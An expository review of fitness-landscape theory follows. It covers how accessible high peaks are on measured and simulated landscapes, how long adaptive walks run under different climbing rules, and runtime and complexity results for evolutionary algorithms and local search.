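Reviews published within weeks of each other in 2026 still give different impressions of how accessible high-fitness genotypes are on rugged landscapes. Parks and colleagues write that on strongly rugged landscapes most of these genotypes are out of reach, because every route to them includes a step that lowers fitness. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, list among the field's experimental findings that a landscape can be both rugged and broadly accessible.

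Some of the disagreement arises because "reachable" can mean either that at least one open route leads to a peak or that a population is likely to end there. Franke and colleagues used the first, weaker sense when they sided with Fisher against Wright, arguing that as mutations are added, the number of routes usually grows faster than the chance of each being open falls. On a purely random landscape with four possible letters at each of many sites, an average peak's basin contains about 53% of all genotypes, according to Srivastava and colleagues. Even there, most peaks are reachable from most places in the weaker sense. But each genotype then lies in a huge number of basins at once, and a walk from it can end at only one of their peaks.

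Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, tested the stronger sense. On random landscapes, only about 25% of their simulated walks ended on the highest 14% of peaks. When they repeated the test on *folA* and five other measured landscapes, the share ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. The *folA* result is therefore real but not typical, and it is no better than a rough Mount Fuji landscape of the same size and ruggedness would give.

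Li and Zhang also corrected Papkou and colleagues' claim that 514 peaks is about the number in a maximally rugged landscape, which had made the easy climbing look surprising. That estimate used the 1 in 28 chance that a random variant beats its 27 neighbours, but a working variant has a better chance because many of its neighbours are broken. When Li and Zhang shuffled the fitness values, they got 1,487 peaks by shuffling only the working variants and 5,913 by shuffling all of them.

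The table gives peak counts from Li and Zhang and, in the last three rows, from Westmann and colleagues. The final column compares each count with the average after shuffling.

| Landscape | Variants measured | Share of all combinations | Peaks | Compared with shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *folA*, all variants | 261,382 | 99.7% | 4,055 | 43% |
| *folA*, working variants and their neighbours | 135,178 | Not applicable | 514 | 9% or 35% |
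| Ribosome-binding site, *E. coli* | 197,890 | 75.5% | 2,388 | 27% |
| Transfer RNA, yeast | 4,176 | 80.6% | 85 | 27% |
| Spike protein, SARS-CoV-2 | 32,739 | 99.9% | 135 | 7% |
| Fluorescent protein, sea anemone | 8,192 | 100% | 75 | 13% |
| Protein GB1 | 149,362 | 93.3% | 182 | 9% |
| CRP binding site | 31,975 | 49% | 2,154 | 93% |
| Fis binding site | 43,222 | 66% | 2,312 | 96% |
| IHF binding site | 41,325 | 63% | 2,453 | 103% |

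Li and Zhang conclude that ruggedness is a major determinant of how often walks reach high peaks. The relationship is strong in their simulated landscapes, but the measured ones follow it less closely. The fluorescent protein has relatively few peaks, yet it has the lowest share of successful walks, 32.4%. It also has the strongest correlation between peak height and basin size. High peaks thus commonly have large basins, but large basins don't guarantee that walks succeed.

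Because of problems like these, Srivastava and colleagues propose judging a landscape by where walks end. Their measure, navigational ruggedness, is one minus the average height of the peaks where walks end, with height measured as a fraction of the highest peak. In the worked example, a walk that starts at a random point and takes random uphill steps reaches 111 about 69% of the time and otherwise stops at 000, which is 54% as high. The average height is 86%, so the navigational ruggedness is 0.14. Counting both peaks equally would give 0.23.

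#### How much depends on the threshold

Whether a walk counts as trapped depends on what counts as a high peak. When Li and Zhang put the broken *folA* variants back, the number of peaks rose from 514 to 4,055, and 69.1% of walks still ended in the top 14% of peaks. But that top 14% now contains 567 peaks, and only about 106 peaks in the whole landscape are fitter than the natural gene, so roughly 450 of these "high" peaks are less fit than the natural gene. Most of the added peaks are probably noise, since they lie among broken enzymes whose fitness hardly differs.

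The standard for a successful walk is much stricter for the binding sites. The natural Fis site has 97% of the greatest strength measured, so a walk that ends at 96% counts as a failure. High peaks are also rarer there, making up 3% to 8% of all peaks, compared with 14% in *folA*. The gap between 10–15% and 76.5% therefore overstates how much the landscapes differ.

A walk may also climb a long way before local peaks can stop it. *Experimental Rugged Fitness Landscape in Protein Sequence Space* examined a coat protein of a virus that infects bacteria, and found no local peaks in the lower half of the climb and a very large number above it. The researchers inferred this from a fitted NK model, which is weaker evidence than a complete measurement. On such a landscape, selection would always produce a large improvement but almost never find the best protein.

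#### How much depends on the sites

A study that picks strongly interacting sites should find more closed routes, but the effect is hard to predict. GB1 has only 9% as many peaks as its shuffled version, even though Wu and colleagues chose sites that interact strongly. In *folA*, one dominant position gave most walks the same early direction. Papkou and colleagues expect more open routes in genes that tolerate more mutations, and fewer at sites that depend more tightly on each other, such as those that carry out an enzyme's reaction.

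In theory, a landscape can have many peaks that are all easy to reach if every mutation helps less, or harms more, the more other mutations are present. Srivastava and colleagues report a proof that every peak is then accessible from any variant that has only some of that peak's mutations, whatever order the missing ones are added in. Removing any one mutation from a peak lowers fitness, so that mutation helps when all the others are present. It must help at least as much when fewer of them are present, so every step towards the peak raises fitness.

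Das, Direito and colleagues (2020), in *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs*, modelled landscapes in which each mutation raises resistance to an antibiotic but slows growth when the drug is absent. At intermediate doses these landscapes are very rugged, yet all the peaks remain accessible from the natural variant. This trade-off can't explain the *folA* results, because Papkou and colleagues report that their data are not consistent with it.

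#### Simulated and real populations

All these figures for how often populations reach high peaks come from simulations on measured landscapes. Most let one mutation take over at a time, but Papkou and colleagues also simulated 2,600 whole populations with competing mutants, and 73.1% of them reached a high peak within 100,000 generations.

Population size can change the outcome, though not always in the same direction. Chance can move a small population off a low peak, as Wright proposed. When Westmann and colleagues simulated populations of only 100, the share that reached high peaks rose to between 18% and 21%. But in the eight other measured landscapes covered by *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, larger populations generally reached higher peaks, though an intermediate size did best in two.

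Very large populations can also cross a valley without the population as a whole losing fitness. A few individuals with a harmful mutation may survive long enough for one of them to acquire a second mutation that makes it fitter than the rest. Simple adaptive walks leave this out, so they can overstate how hard it is for a population to leave a peak. They also leave out recombination, the mixing of genes between individuals. Srivastava and colleagues report that recombination makes stalling on a local peak more likely, because it breaks up combinations that work well together.

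Experiments with real evolving populations are harder to interpret because researchers rarely know the surrounding landscape. *Inferring protein fitness landscapes from laboratory evolution experiments* describes 15 rounds of mutation and selection on mouse dihydrofolate reductase. The sequences moved steadily away from the natural one and from each other, but they covered only a small fraction of the possibilities, so researchers can't tell from them how many higher peaks were missed. In the yeast experiment described in the first section, lineages ended up on separate peaks, but the experiment lasted only 448 generations, whereas the simulated *folA* populations that reached a high peak took a median of 4,870.

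## How many steps an uphill walk takes before it stops

An adaptive walk always ends at a local peak, but it may take one step or hundreds to get there. When a landscape is too large to measure, theorists calculate the average number of steps from a few assumptions about how a population moves and how fit the neighbouring genotypes are.

### The mutational landscape model

John Gillespie proposed the standard assumptions in the early 1980s, and *The Population Genetics of Adaptation* (Orr 2002) developed them further. Under these assumptions, a population whose members all share one DNA sequence enters a new environment, where some of the sequence's one-mutation neighbours are fitter. Selection is strong and mutations are rare, so the whole population moves uphill together, one mutation at a time. After each step it has a new set of neighbours, whose fitnesses are drawn independently from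 the same distribution as before, as in the House of Cards landscape.

Sequences two mutations away hardly matter in this model. Orr estimates that if two mutations help only in combination, the pair takes on the order of 1/μ² generations to spread, where μ is the mutation rate per DNA letter. At one mutation per billion copies, that is 10^18 generations.

Most mutants with an advantage still disappear, because a lone individual can easily leave no offspring. A mutant with a small advantage s spreads with a probability of about 2s. If three neighbours have advantages of 1%, 2% and 3%, their chances of being the next to spread are therefore 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

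This fixation-weighted rule (a mutation is fixed once the whole population carries it) lies between random hill climbing, which takes any better neighbour, and steepest hill climbing, which takes the best one. Orr showed that if the present sequence ranks 50th among itself and its neighbours, the next one ranks 13th on average under this rule, exactly halfway between 25th for the random walk and 1st for the steepest.

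### Walk lengths on a random landscape

Let L be the number of neighbours each candidate has, which equals the number of sites if each site has two states, and let u be the fraction of all candidates that score higher than the present one. On a random landscape, about uL of the neighbours score higher, so a walk usually stops once u has fallen to around 1/L.

A random walk is equally likely to land anywhere in the better fraction, so each step multiplies u by a random number between 0 and 1. The logarithm of such a number averages −1, so ln u falls by 1 per step on average. It has to fall by roughly ln L in total, so the walk takes about ln L steps. *Phase transition in random adaptive walks on correlated fitness landscapes* (Park, Szendro and colleagues, 2014) gives the more exact figure of ln L + 0.1 for a random start.

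Steepest walks are much shorter. The first step leads to the best of L neighbours, and a second step follows only if the best of the next L is better still, which has probability 1/2. For a third step, the best scores of three successive batches must come in rising order, which has probability 1/6. In general, the walk takes at least l steps with probability 1/l!, so the average length is 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + … = e − 1, or about 1.7. This average does not depend on L as long as L is large. *Greedy adaptive walks on a correlated fitness landscape* (Park, Neidhart and Krug, 2015) attributes the result to Orr, who published it in 2003.

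The length of the fixation-weighted walk depends on the distribution of scores. Suppose the distribution has an exponential tail, so the share of candidates above a given score shrinks by a factor of e for each extra unit of score. Better neighbours then exceed the present score by one unit on average. Weighting each by the size of its gain raises the average gain to two units, so ln u falls by 2 per step instead of 1, and the walk takes about ½ ln L steps.

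*Adaptive walks and extreme value theory* (Neidhart and Krug, 2011) gives the constants missing from this argument. If the starting point has n better neighbours, a random walk takes about ln n + 1.1 steps and a fixation-weighted walk takes about ½ ln n + 1.2. With 49 better neighbours, the formulas predict 5.0 steps for the random walk and 3.1 to 3.2 for the fixation-weighted walk. Orr's simulations gave 4.99 and 3.18.

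#### Other score distributions

Neidhart and Krug also extended the result to other tails. The walk takes about β ln n steps, with β = (1 − κ)/(2 − κ), where κ measures how heavy the tail is:

| Distribution of scores | κ | β |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all better neighbours equally good | Very negative | Close to 1 |
| Uniform between two limits | −1 | 2/3 |
| Exponential or normal | 0 | 1/2 |
| Heavy tail | 1/2 | 1/3 |
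| Tail so heavy that the average is infinite | 1 | 0 |

When scores have an upper limit, the better neighbours have similar scores, so weighting them by their gains is close to choosing among them at random. When the distribution of scores has a very heavy tail, one neighbour's gain is usually much larger than the others, and the walk behaves like one that always takes the largest gain.

The derivation uses Gillespie's simplifying assumption that the walk keeps the same neighbours throughout. This reduces accuracy only a little, because a new set of neighbours moves a candidate ranked j to about rank j + 1 on average.

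But the formula assumes that a mutant's chance of spreading is proportional to its advantage, which can't hold for large advantages because a probability can't exceed 1. *Adaptive walks and distribution of beneficial fitness effects* (Seetharaman and Jain, 2013) uses a more exact formula, under which mutants with very large advantages are all almost certain to spread, so which of them does so first is nearly random. In its simulations, walks were shortest with exponential tails, not heavy ones.

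### One thousand neighbours

On an additive landscape, a random start has about half its sites in the worse state. Each step corrects one site and no later step undoes it, so a walk takes about L/2 steps under any rule. With L = 1,000 and a random start, the average numbers of steps are:

| Rule | Random landscape | Additive landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest | 1.7 | 500 |
| Fixation-weighted, exponential scores | 3.5 from ½ ln L, or 4.2 with the constant | 500 |
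| Random | 7 | 500 |
| Reluctant | 500 | 500 |

The reluctant walk always takes the smallest available gain. It has no known biological counterpart, but Nowak and Krug (2015) included it for comparison in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*. In their simulations, it took about L/2 steps even on a random landscape.

Those extra steps don't lead to a higher end point. Nowak and Krug found that the fraction of candidates scoring above the end point averages 0.40/L for a steepest walk, 0.62/L for a random walk and 1/L for a reluctant one. With 1,000 neighbours and normally distributed scores, the walks end about 3.5, 3.4 and 3.3 standard deviations above the average score. The landscape's global peak is about 37 standard deviations above the average, so all three walks stop less than a tenth of the way up.

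A steepest walk here scores about 2,700 candidates, including the neighbours of its end point, and finishes on the best of them. Picking the best of 2,700 independent random draws would work just as well.

Short walks also concentrate the improvement in a few steps. In Orr's simulations, the first step provided at least 30% of the total gain on average, and the largest step at least half. Orr compares this with an experiment in which the virus φX174 adapted to high temperature through five mutations, the first of which accounted for about 75% of the gain. The result fits the prediction only loosely, because the theory assumes weaker selection than the experiment used.

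### How a slope lengthens the walk

Most real landscapes lie between the two columns of the table. Park and colleagues (2014) studied this range with the rough Mount Fuji model, in which each step towards a reference candidate adds a fixed amount c to the score, and each candidate's score also includes its own random noise. Their climber starts with every site different from the reference and moves to any neighbour with a higher score.

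Suppose the noise is exponential with mean a, and the current candidate has noise x. A neighbour one step closer to the reference gains c in fitness from the slope, so it is better if its noise exceeds x − c. When exponential noise exceeds a threshold, the average excess is a, whatever the threshold. The next candidate's noise is therefore x − c + a on average, a change of a − c.

If c is less than a, the noise part of the score rises at each step until it nears a ln L, where none of the L neighbours is likely to be better. The walk takes about ln L/(1 − c/a) steps to reach that point. With 1,000 sites, that is about 14 steps when the slope c is half of a, compared with about 7 when c is zero.

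If c is greater than a, the noise part stops rising and a steady share of the neighbours in the reference's direction remains fitter. The walk changes a sizeable share of all the sites before it stops, so its length is proportional to L. At c = a, the length grows as the square of ln L. Park and colleagues (2014) call this change in scaling a phase transition, although with only 1,000 sites it would be gradual, spread over slopes within roughly 15% of the threshold.

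The threshold slope depends on where the walk starts and how each step is chosen. It is about 1.2a for a walk that starts halfway to the reference, because some steps in the wrong direction raise the score by chance. It is 2a under the fixation-weighted rule with small advantages. That rule favours neighbours whose noise happens to be high, which doubles the average excess over the threshold, so the slope has to be twice as steep to compensate.

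Only exponential tails have a threshold of this kind. With a thinner tail, such as that of normal noise, the average excess shrinks as the noise part rises, so any upward slope eventually exceeds it and the walk length is proportional to L. With a heavier tail, the excess keeps growing and the walk length stays logarithmic however steep the slope, even though a large landscape almost certainly has an uphill route to the reference. (The paper's closing summary swaps these two cases, but its derivation and simulations support the version given here.) *Length of adaptive walk on uncorrelated and correlated fitness landscapes* (2014), which uses a different model with correlated scores, also reports that walk length can be proportional to L with bounded or exponential tails but not with heavy ones.

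A landscape may have to be very large before a small slope produces a long walk. With normally distributed noise and 1,000 sites, a walk is likely to stop when only one neighbour in 1,000 would have enough noise to be better. Noise values above that level exceed it by about 0.28 standard deviations on average, so a slope well below 0.28 standard deviations would still give a short walk.

### Why the steepest walk is not always the best

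Taking the largest immediate gain can be a poor choice on a sloped landscape. Park and colleagues (2015) calculated the length of steepest walks, which take the largest gain at every step, for Gumbel noise, which has an exponential tail with a = 1. On a landscape with slope c, a steepest walk from the far side averages at most 1 + e^c steps, however many sites there are. With a slope of 2, the average is about 7.5 steps.

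That slope is well above the threshold for a random walk. By the 2014 formula, a random walk should stay above its threshold until only about 5% of the sites still differ from the reference. On 1,000 sites, it would take hundreds of steps and gain well over 1,000 points from the slope, while the steepest walk would gain about 15. The steepest walk stops so early because it picks the neighbour with the most favourable noise out of nearly 1,000, and the slope is then usually too weak to make any further neighbour better. If the noise has a thinner tail than an exponential distribution, though, even a steepest walk crosses the whole landscape when L is large enough.

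Nowak and Krug found a milder version of this effect in simulations of the NK model. With 256 sites and an intermediate number of randomly chosen partners per site, reluctant walks ended highest, followed by random walks and then steepest walks. When the partners were adjacent sites or formed separate blocks, steepest walks ended highest. The cause of the reversal is not established. Smaller steps may leave more improvements available later, since reluctant walks with random partners were so long that each site flipped several times on average.

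A reluctant search would require many fitness evaluations in practice. It has to score every neighbour before each step to find the smallest gain, while a random walk can move as soon as it finds any improvement.

#### Long walks on landscapes with many peaks

When the sites form separate blocks, a walk on the NK landscape consists of independent walks, one per block, and their lengths add up. A thousand sites in blocks of ten give 100 small random landscapes. A random uphill walk takes about ln 10 = 2.3 steps in each, or roughly 230 in total. This landscape has about 10^197 peaks, so having many peaks doesn't by itself make a walk short.

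Nowak and Krug found that, for a given number of partners, walks were longest and ended highest when the partners were random, and shortest and ended lowest when they were in separate blocks. Adjacent partners gave results in between. The arrangement affected the clustering of peaks even more. With an intermediate number of partners, the peaks where walks ended had almost 50 times as many other peaks two flips away with blocks as with random partners.

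The walk reaches the highest final score when each site has a few partners, rather than none or many. The two extremes partly explain why. Suppose each of 1,000 sites contributes a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On the additive landscape, the walk ends with the better of two draws at every site, for a total of about 560. On the fully random landscape, the global peak is about twice as high, near 1,170, but a steepest walk ends at only about 110. A few partners per site raise the highest available scores without stopping the walk so early.

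#### Ruggedness near the top

The landscape around a walk also becomes more rugged as the walk climbs. In *The Changing Geometry of a Fitness Landscape Along an Adaptive Walk*, Greene and Crona (2013) simulated walks on NK and rough Mount Fuji landscapes and found that sign epistasis became more frequent with each step. They attribute this to regression to the mean. When a walk makes two changes late in its climb, the three candidates it visits all have unusually high scores. The fourth candidate, which has only the second change, was not selected for its score and so tends to be closer to the average. It is often worse than the starting point, so the second change is harmful without the first. Sampling such sets of four at the start of a search will therefore tend to underestimate the ruggedness that the search meets later.

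#### Walks on measured landscapes

Simulated walks on measured landscapes are mostly short. *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein* describes 10,000 walks on each of two landscapes, starting from genotypes in the bottom 5% by fitness. The walks ended before ten steps in 96% of cases on the RNA landscape and 84% on the protein landscape. Median fitness passed 90% of the maximum after six steps for the RNA and four for the protein. None of the RNA walks reached the maximum within ten steps, and only 6% came within 5% of it.

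In *Analysis of statistical correlations between properties of adaptive walks in fitness landscapes*, Reia and Campos (2020) compared random and fixation-weighted walks on 640 variants of the yeast protein Hsp90, with changes at six sites. Most of the landscape's six peaks are three mutations from the natural protein, and walks under both rules tended to take the shortest routes, which were largely the same for both. These data can't show whether walk length grows with L or with ln L, because walks on an additive landscape with so few sites would also be short.

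### What changes in a large population

As a population grows, the first assumption to fail is that mutants appear one at a time. Several helpful mutants then spread at once, and the fittest tends to displace the others. Park and colleagues (2015) explain that if nearly every better neighbour appears while one mutant is still spreading, the population behaves like a steepest walk. On a random landscape with 1,000 neighbours, this would shorten the average walk from about four steps to fewer than two.

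The steepest-walk description still holds only if double mutants are rare. Franke and colleagues note that a large enough natural population always contains some, and the walk can then continue past a local peak if one of them is fitter. A sequence with 1,000 two-state sites has 499,500 neighbours two mutations away, and on a random landscape only one peak in 500 is fitter than all of them. Orr warns that RNA viruses may already mutate fast enough to fix two changes together.

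Neidhart and Krug describe a process in which, in the limit of an infinite population, the most common genotype jumps from peak to peak and stops only at the global one. For finite populations, *The distribution of fitness effects during adaptive walks* points out that advantages smaller than about one divided by the population size are too weak for selection to act on. Close to an optimum, mutations therefore spread by chance, and the 2s rule no longer applies.

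The slope transition appears to depend less on these assumptions. Park and colleagues (2014) cite simulations of genetically diverse populations, outside the rare-mutation regime, that still showed both walks with length proportional to ln L and walks with length proportional to L.

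## How long each improvement takes to find

The length of an uphill walk counts only the changes that the search keeps. Before finding each one, the search may have to score a handful of candidates or billions. In runtime analysis, a branch of theoretical computer science, researchers prove how many candidates an algorithm has to score, on average, before it first produces the best one. According to *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020), they usually take a worst-case view, looking for limits that hold for every problem of a given size. They mostly study very simple algorithms, for which exact answers are possible.

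### The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm

The simplest of these is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent and one offspring. It works on a string of n bits:

1. Start with a random string.
2. Copy it, flipping each bit independently with probability 1/n.
3. Keep the copy if its score is no worse than the original's. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat from step 2.

On average, one bit flips per copy. With 100 bits, 37% of copies have no flips, 37% have one, 18% have two, and about one in 300 has five or more. Any string can therefore turn into any other in a single copy, so unlike a one-bit climber, this algorithm always leaves a local peak eventually.

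In *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy*, Doerr and Kötzing (2021) explain a simple way to calculate the algorithm's running time by grouping the strings into levels by score. The algorithm never accepts a lower score, so once it leaves a level it doesn't return. If each copy has a chance p of reaching a higher level, the average wait is 1/p evaluations. The expected total is the sum of these waits, each multiplied by the chance that the search visits that level.

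### Three test functions

OneMax scores a string of n bits by counting its ones. If j bits are still zeros, the usual way to improve is to flip one of them and leave the other n − 1 bits alone. This happens with probability about j/(en), because each bit flips with probability 1/n and the other bits all stay unchanged with probability close to 1/e. The average wait is therefore about en/j evaluations. With 100 bits, it is about 5 evaluations when half the bits are wrong, 27 when ten are wrong and 270 when only one is.

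Adding up the waits gives roughly e n ln n evaluations. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives a more exact formula, which yields about 1,070 evaluations for 100 bits, with more than half of them spent on the last five bits. A climber that flips exactly one random bit each time would need only about 450. Multiple flips make an easy climb take more than twice as long, but without them the algorithm could not leave a local peak.

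LeadingOnes counts the ones before the first zero, so 11101111 scores 3. The score rises only if that zero flips and all the ones before it stay unchanged. With 100 bits, the wait for an improvement grows from 100 evaluations at the start of the string to 270 at the end, and averages 171. Bits after the first zero don't affect the score, so they stay random, and about half of them are already ones when the search reaches them. The search therefore needs about 50 improvements, which take about 8,570 evaluations. For large n, the total is about 0.86n².

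On OneMax, a random string also has about 50 wrong bits, but the search can fix them in any order. Having to fix them in one set order makes the search eight times as long. Tuning the mutation rate doesn't help much. The best fixed rate, about 1.59/n, reduces the time only to 0.77n², according to *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023). Lowering the rate as the ones accumulate would reduce it to about 0.68n².

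Jump with gap k is the same as OneMax until only k zeros remain. Strings with fewer zeros score very badly, except for the all-ones string, which has the highest score. To reach it from a string with k zeros, the search has to flip all k zeros in the same copy and leave the other n − k bits alone. The probability of this is (1/n)^k × (1 − 1/n)^(n−k), so the wait is about e n^k copies. Doerr and Kötzing proved that a search from a random string avoids this jump with a probability of only about 2^−n, however wide the gap is.

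The table gives the times for 100 bits, with independent sampling for comparison:

| Search | Approximate formula | Evaluations | At 1,000 evaluations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | e n ln n | 1,070 | 1 second |
| LeadingOnes | 0.86n² | 8,570 | 9 seconds |
| Jump, gap of 2 | e n² | 27,000 | 27 seconds |
| Jump, gap of 3 | e n³ | 2.7 million | 44 minutes |
| Jump, gap of 5 | e n⁵ | 2.6 × 10^10 | 10 months |
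| Independent sampling | 2^n | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^19 years |

### Partial credit and gaps

About one copy in 345 has exactly five flipped bits, and only one of the 75 million ways to choose five bits out of 100 crosses a gap of five. Crossing it therefore takes about 345 × 75 million evaluations, which is the 2.6 × 10^10 in the table. On OneMax, the same last five bits take only about 600 evaluations, because each bit raises fitness by itself and the waits are added together, as they were for the eight blocks in the first section. Each further bit in a gap multiplies the wait by about 100, while each further bit that raises fitness by itself adds at most 270 evaluations.

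Even one checkpoint inside the gap greatly shortens the search. Suppose that strings with 98 ones scored between those with 95 ones and the all-ones string. The search could then flip any three of the five zeros together first, which would take about 265,000 evaluations because any of ten sets of three would work. Flipping the last two zeros would take another 27,000, for a total of about 290,000, roughly 90,000 times fewer than without the checkpoint. A checkpoint at 97 ones would help less, because the last three zeros would have to flip together and only one set of three would work. The total would then be about 2.7 million.

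*Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011) reports that the (1+1) algorithm needs on the order of n ln n evaluations on any score that adds a fixed amount for each correct bit, even if the amount differs from bit to bit. One such score is BinVal, which reads the string as a binary number, so each bit is worth more than all the bits after it combined. BinVal and LeadingOnes both give priority to early bits, but only BinVal rewards a correct late bit while earlier ones are wrong.

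When the gap is wide enough, stepwise search takes longer than independent sampling. At a gap of 15 on 100 bits, the (1+1) algorithm needs about 2.4 × 10^30 evaluations, nearly twice as many as independent sampling, because it keeps returning to strings with 85 ones. Higher mutation rates reduce the time needed to cross the gap, but *The Runtime of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2019) reports that for a gap of fixed width k, the time still grows at least as fast as n^k, where n is the number of bits.

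### Slow climbs without a gap

A search can also be slow because it has to make too many improvements, even when each one is easy to find. Theorists have built landscapes called long k-paths to show this. Each landscape contains a path of bit strings with steadily rising scores, where each string differs from the next by one bit. All other strings score worse than any string on the path. A shortcut past k or more strings on the path requires flipping at least k bits at once.

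A long k-path has about k × 2^(n/k) strings. With 100 bits and k = 10, that is 10,230 strings, and each step takes about 270 evaluations. By Doerr and Kötzing's formula, a search from the start of the path needs at least 2.7 million evaluations, about as many as Jump takes with a gap of three. The search finds a new best string every few hundred evaluations on the long path, but on Jump the score stays flat almost the whole time. With 400 bits and k = 20, the path has about 21 million strings.

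A long route matters only if the search has to take it. Here is a landscape of three bits, with its strings in order of score:

| String | 000 | 001 | 011 | 010 | 110 | 111 | 101 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Each string differs from the next by one bit, so a climber that starts at 000 can visit all eight strings in seven steps. But 000 is also a neighbour of the peak, 100. A steepest climber gets there in one step, and a climber that picks a random improvement takes 3.1 steps on average. The well-known Klee–Minty cube extends this pattern to any number of bits. It has a single peak and an uphill route through all 2^n strings, though a climber with a sensible rule avoids that route.

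Other landscapes are slow to climb under one particular rule for choosing improvements. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) shows how to add two bits to a landscape so that steepest ascent takes 2(k + 1) steps instead of k. Starting from two bits and two steps, repeated additions raise the number of steps to 6, 14 and 30, and to more than 2 × 10^15 at 100 bits. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* cites a similar result by Matoušek and Szabó for climbers that choose among the improvements at random. On some landscapes, such a climber almost certainly needs at least e^(c n^(1/3)) steps from a random start, where c is a positive constant.

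The landscapes in those two results have no reciprocal sign epistasis, so each has a single peak and a direct uphill route to it from every string. Even a landscape that is smooth by every test in the earlier sections can therefore take an impractically long time to climb.

### When every route is long

If every uphill route from some starting point is long, no rule for choosing among the improvements can avoid a long climb. Artem Kaznatcheev showed in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* that some NK landscapes have such starting points even when each site's fitness contribution depends on only two other sites.

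The proof starts from weighted 2-SAT, a puzzle made of true-or-false variables and clauses such as "x is true or y is false". Each clause is worth a fixed number of points if it holds, and the goal of the search is to raise the total by changing one variable at a time.

Kaznatcheev turns the puzzle into an NK landscape with one site for each variable and one for each clause. Each clause's site has that clause's two variables as its partners. The site's table contains the clause's points, plus one extra point whenever the site is in state 1. Once all the clause sites are in state 1, they stay there, and the remaining uphill steps are exactly those of the puzzle. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that in some of these puzzles, every improving route from certain starting points is exponentially long. Some NK landscapes with K = 2 therefore have such starting points too.

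The same conversion shows that finding a peak on these landscapes is PLS-complete, which matters for methods other than climbing. PLS (polynomial local search) is the class of problems that ask for any local peak, however low, when it is fast to produce a starting candidate, to score a candidate, and to either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. A problem in this class is PLS-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

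Most researchers believe that no such method exists. If they are right, no procedure can quickly find a local peak on every NK landscape with K = 2. Large populations, recombination, neutral drift or some undiscovered rule of evolution wouldn't change that. But when K is 0 or 1, a computer can quickly find even the highest peak.

*All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) describes an example whose bits come in groups of eight, linked in a chain. As each group goes through a sequence of ten flips, it causes the next group to go through its own sequence once forwards and once backwards. One group therefore takes 10 steps, two take 10 + 2 × 10 = 30, three take 70, and m groups take 10(2^m − 1). Starting from all zeros, exactly one flip raises the score at each point, so any search that makes only improving single flips follows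 the same route. Twelve groups, or 96 bits, take 40,950 steps, and 24 groups take 168 million.

A program that is given the interactions between bits can still find the best string quickly by working along the chain and keeping track of a few bits at a time. A climber is slow because it changes one bit at a time and never accepts a lower score.

### Which interaction patterns stay easy

The pattern of interactions between bits can sometimes guarantee a short climb, whatever the sizes of their effects. A graph of this pattern has a dot for each bit and a line between any two bits that interact. Theorists often describe the graph by its pathwidth. If a sequence of overlapping groups of at most four bits can cover the graph so that every two interacting bits share a group and each bit appears only in consecutive groups, the pathwidth is at most 3, one less than the maximum group size.

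Kaznatcheev and Volgering review what is known for bits with two states:

| Pattern of interactions | Uphill routes |
|---|---|
| None | All at most n steps |
| Pairs that form a tree, with no closed loops | All at most n(n + 1)/2 steps |
| Pairs, with each bit in at most two | All short |
| Pairs, pathwidth 2, with each bit in at most three | Some exponentially long, even for steepest ascent |
| Pathwidth 3, including some three-way interactions | All exponentially long from a certain start |

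If 100 sites with two possible states each interact in a tree pattern, no fitness climb takes more than 5,050 steps. With three possible states per site, some climbs can be exponentially long, even when the sites interact only along a line. DNA has four letters, so the two-state results may underestimate how long climbs can take in genes.

Kaznatcheev and Volgering conjecture that a short route always exists at pathwidth 2, though a climber may not find it. In *Local search for valued constraint satisfaction parameterized by treedepth*, Kaznatcheev (2024) originally claimed to prove a similar result, that short routes always exist for a broad class of sparse patterns, but withdrew the claim in the July 2026 version, noting that published examples had already contradicted it.

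Some climbers, but not all, are guaranteed to reach the peak quickly on conditionally smooth landscapes. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) defines these as landscapes whose bits can be put in an order such that, once all the earlier bits are right, the next one has a single best state. LeadingOnes and all additive landscapes are examples. On any conditionally smooth landscape, a climber that picks random improvements reaches the peak in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate but does so less and less often, is also fast.

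Steepest ascent can be extremely slow on the same landscapes. *Greed is slow on sparse graphs of oriented valued constraints* (Vazquez Alferez and Kaznatcheev, 2025) describes one with 6m bits on which it takes 7(2^m − 1) steps. For 96 bits that is 458,745 steps, although many methods that are less greedy need only on the order of n² steps for n bits. Steepest ascent is slow here because the largest gain always continues a long cycle of changes, while a random climber soon picks a different improvement and breaks the cycle. Even if a steepest climber makes a random uphill move only one time in ten, its expected time is at most ten times the limit proved for the random climber.

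### From worst cases to typical ones

These proofs show that hard landscapes exist but give little indication of how common they are. NK landscapes with randomly drawn tables are usually quick to climb. In the previous section's example, a random uphill walk on 1,000 sites in blocks of ten took only about 230 steps. But Kaznatcheev argues that biologists have no good evidence for drawing the tables at random, so an average over random tables may be just as unrepresentative as a worst case.

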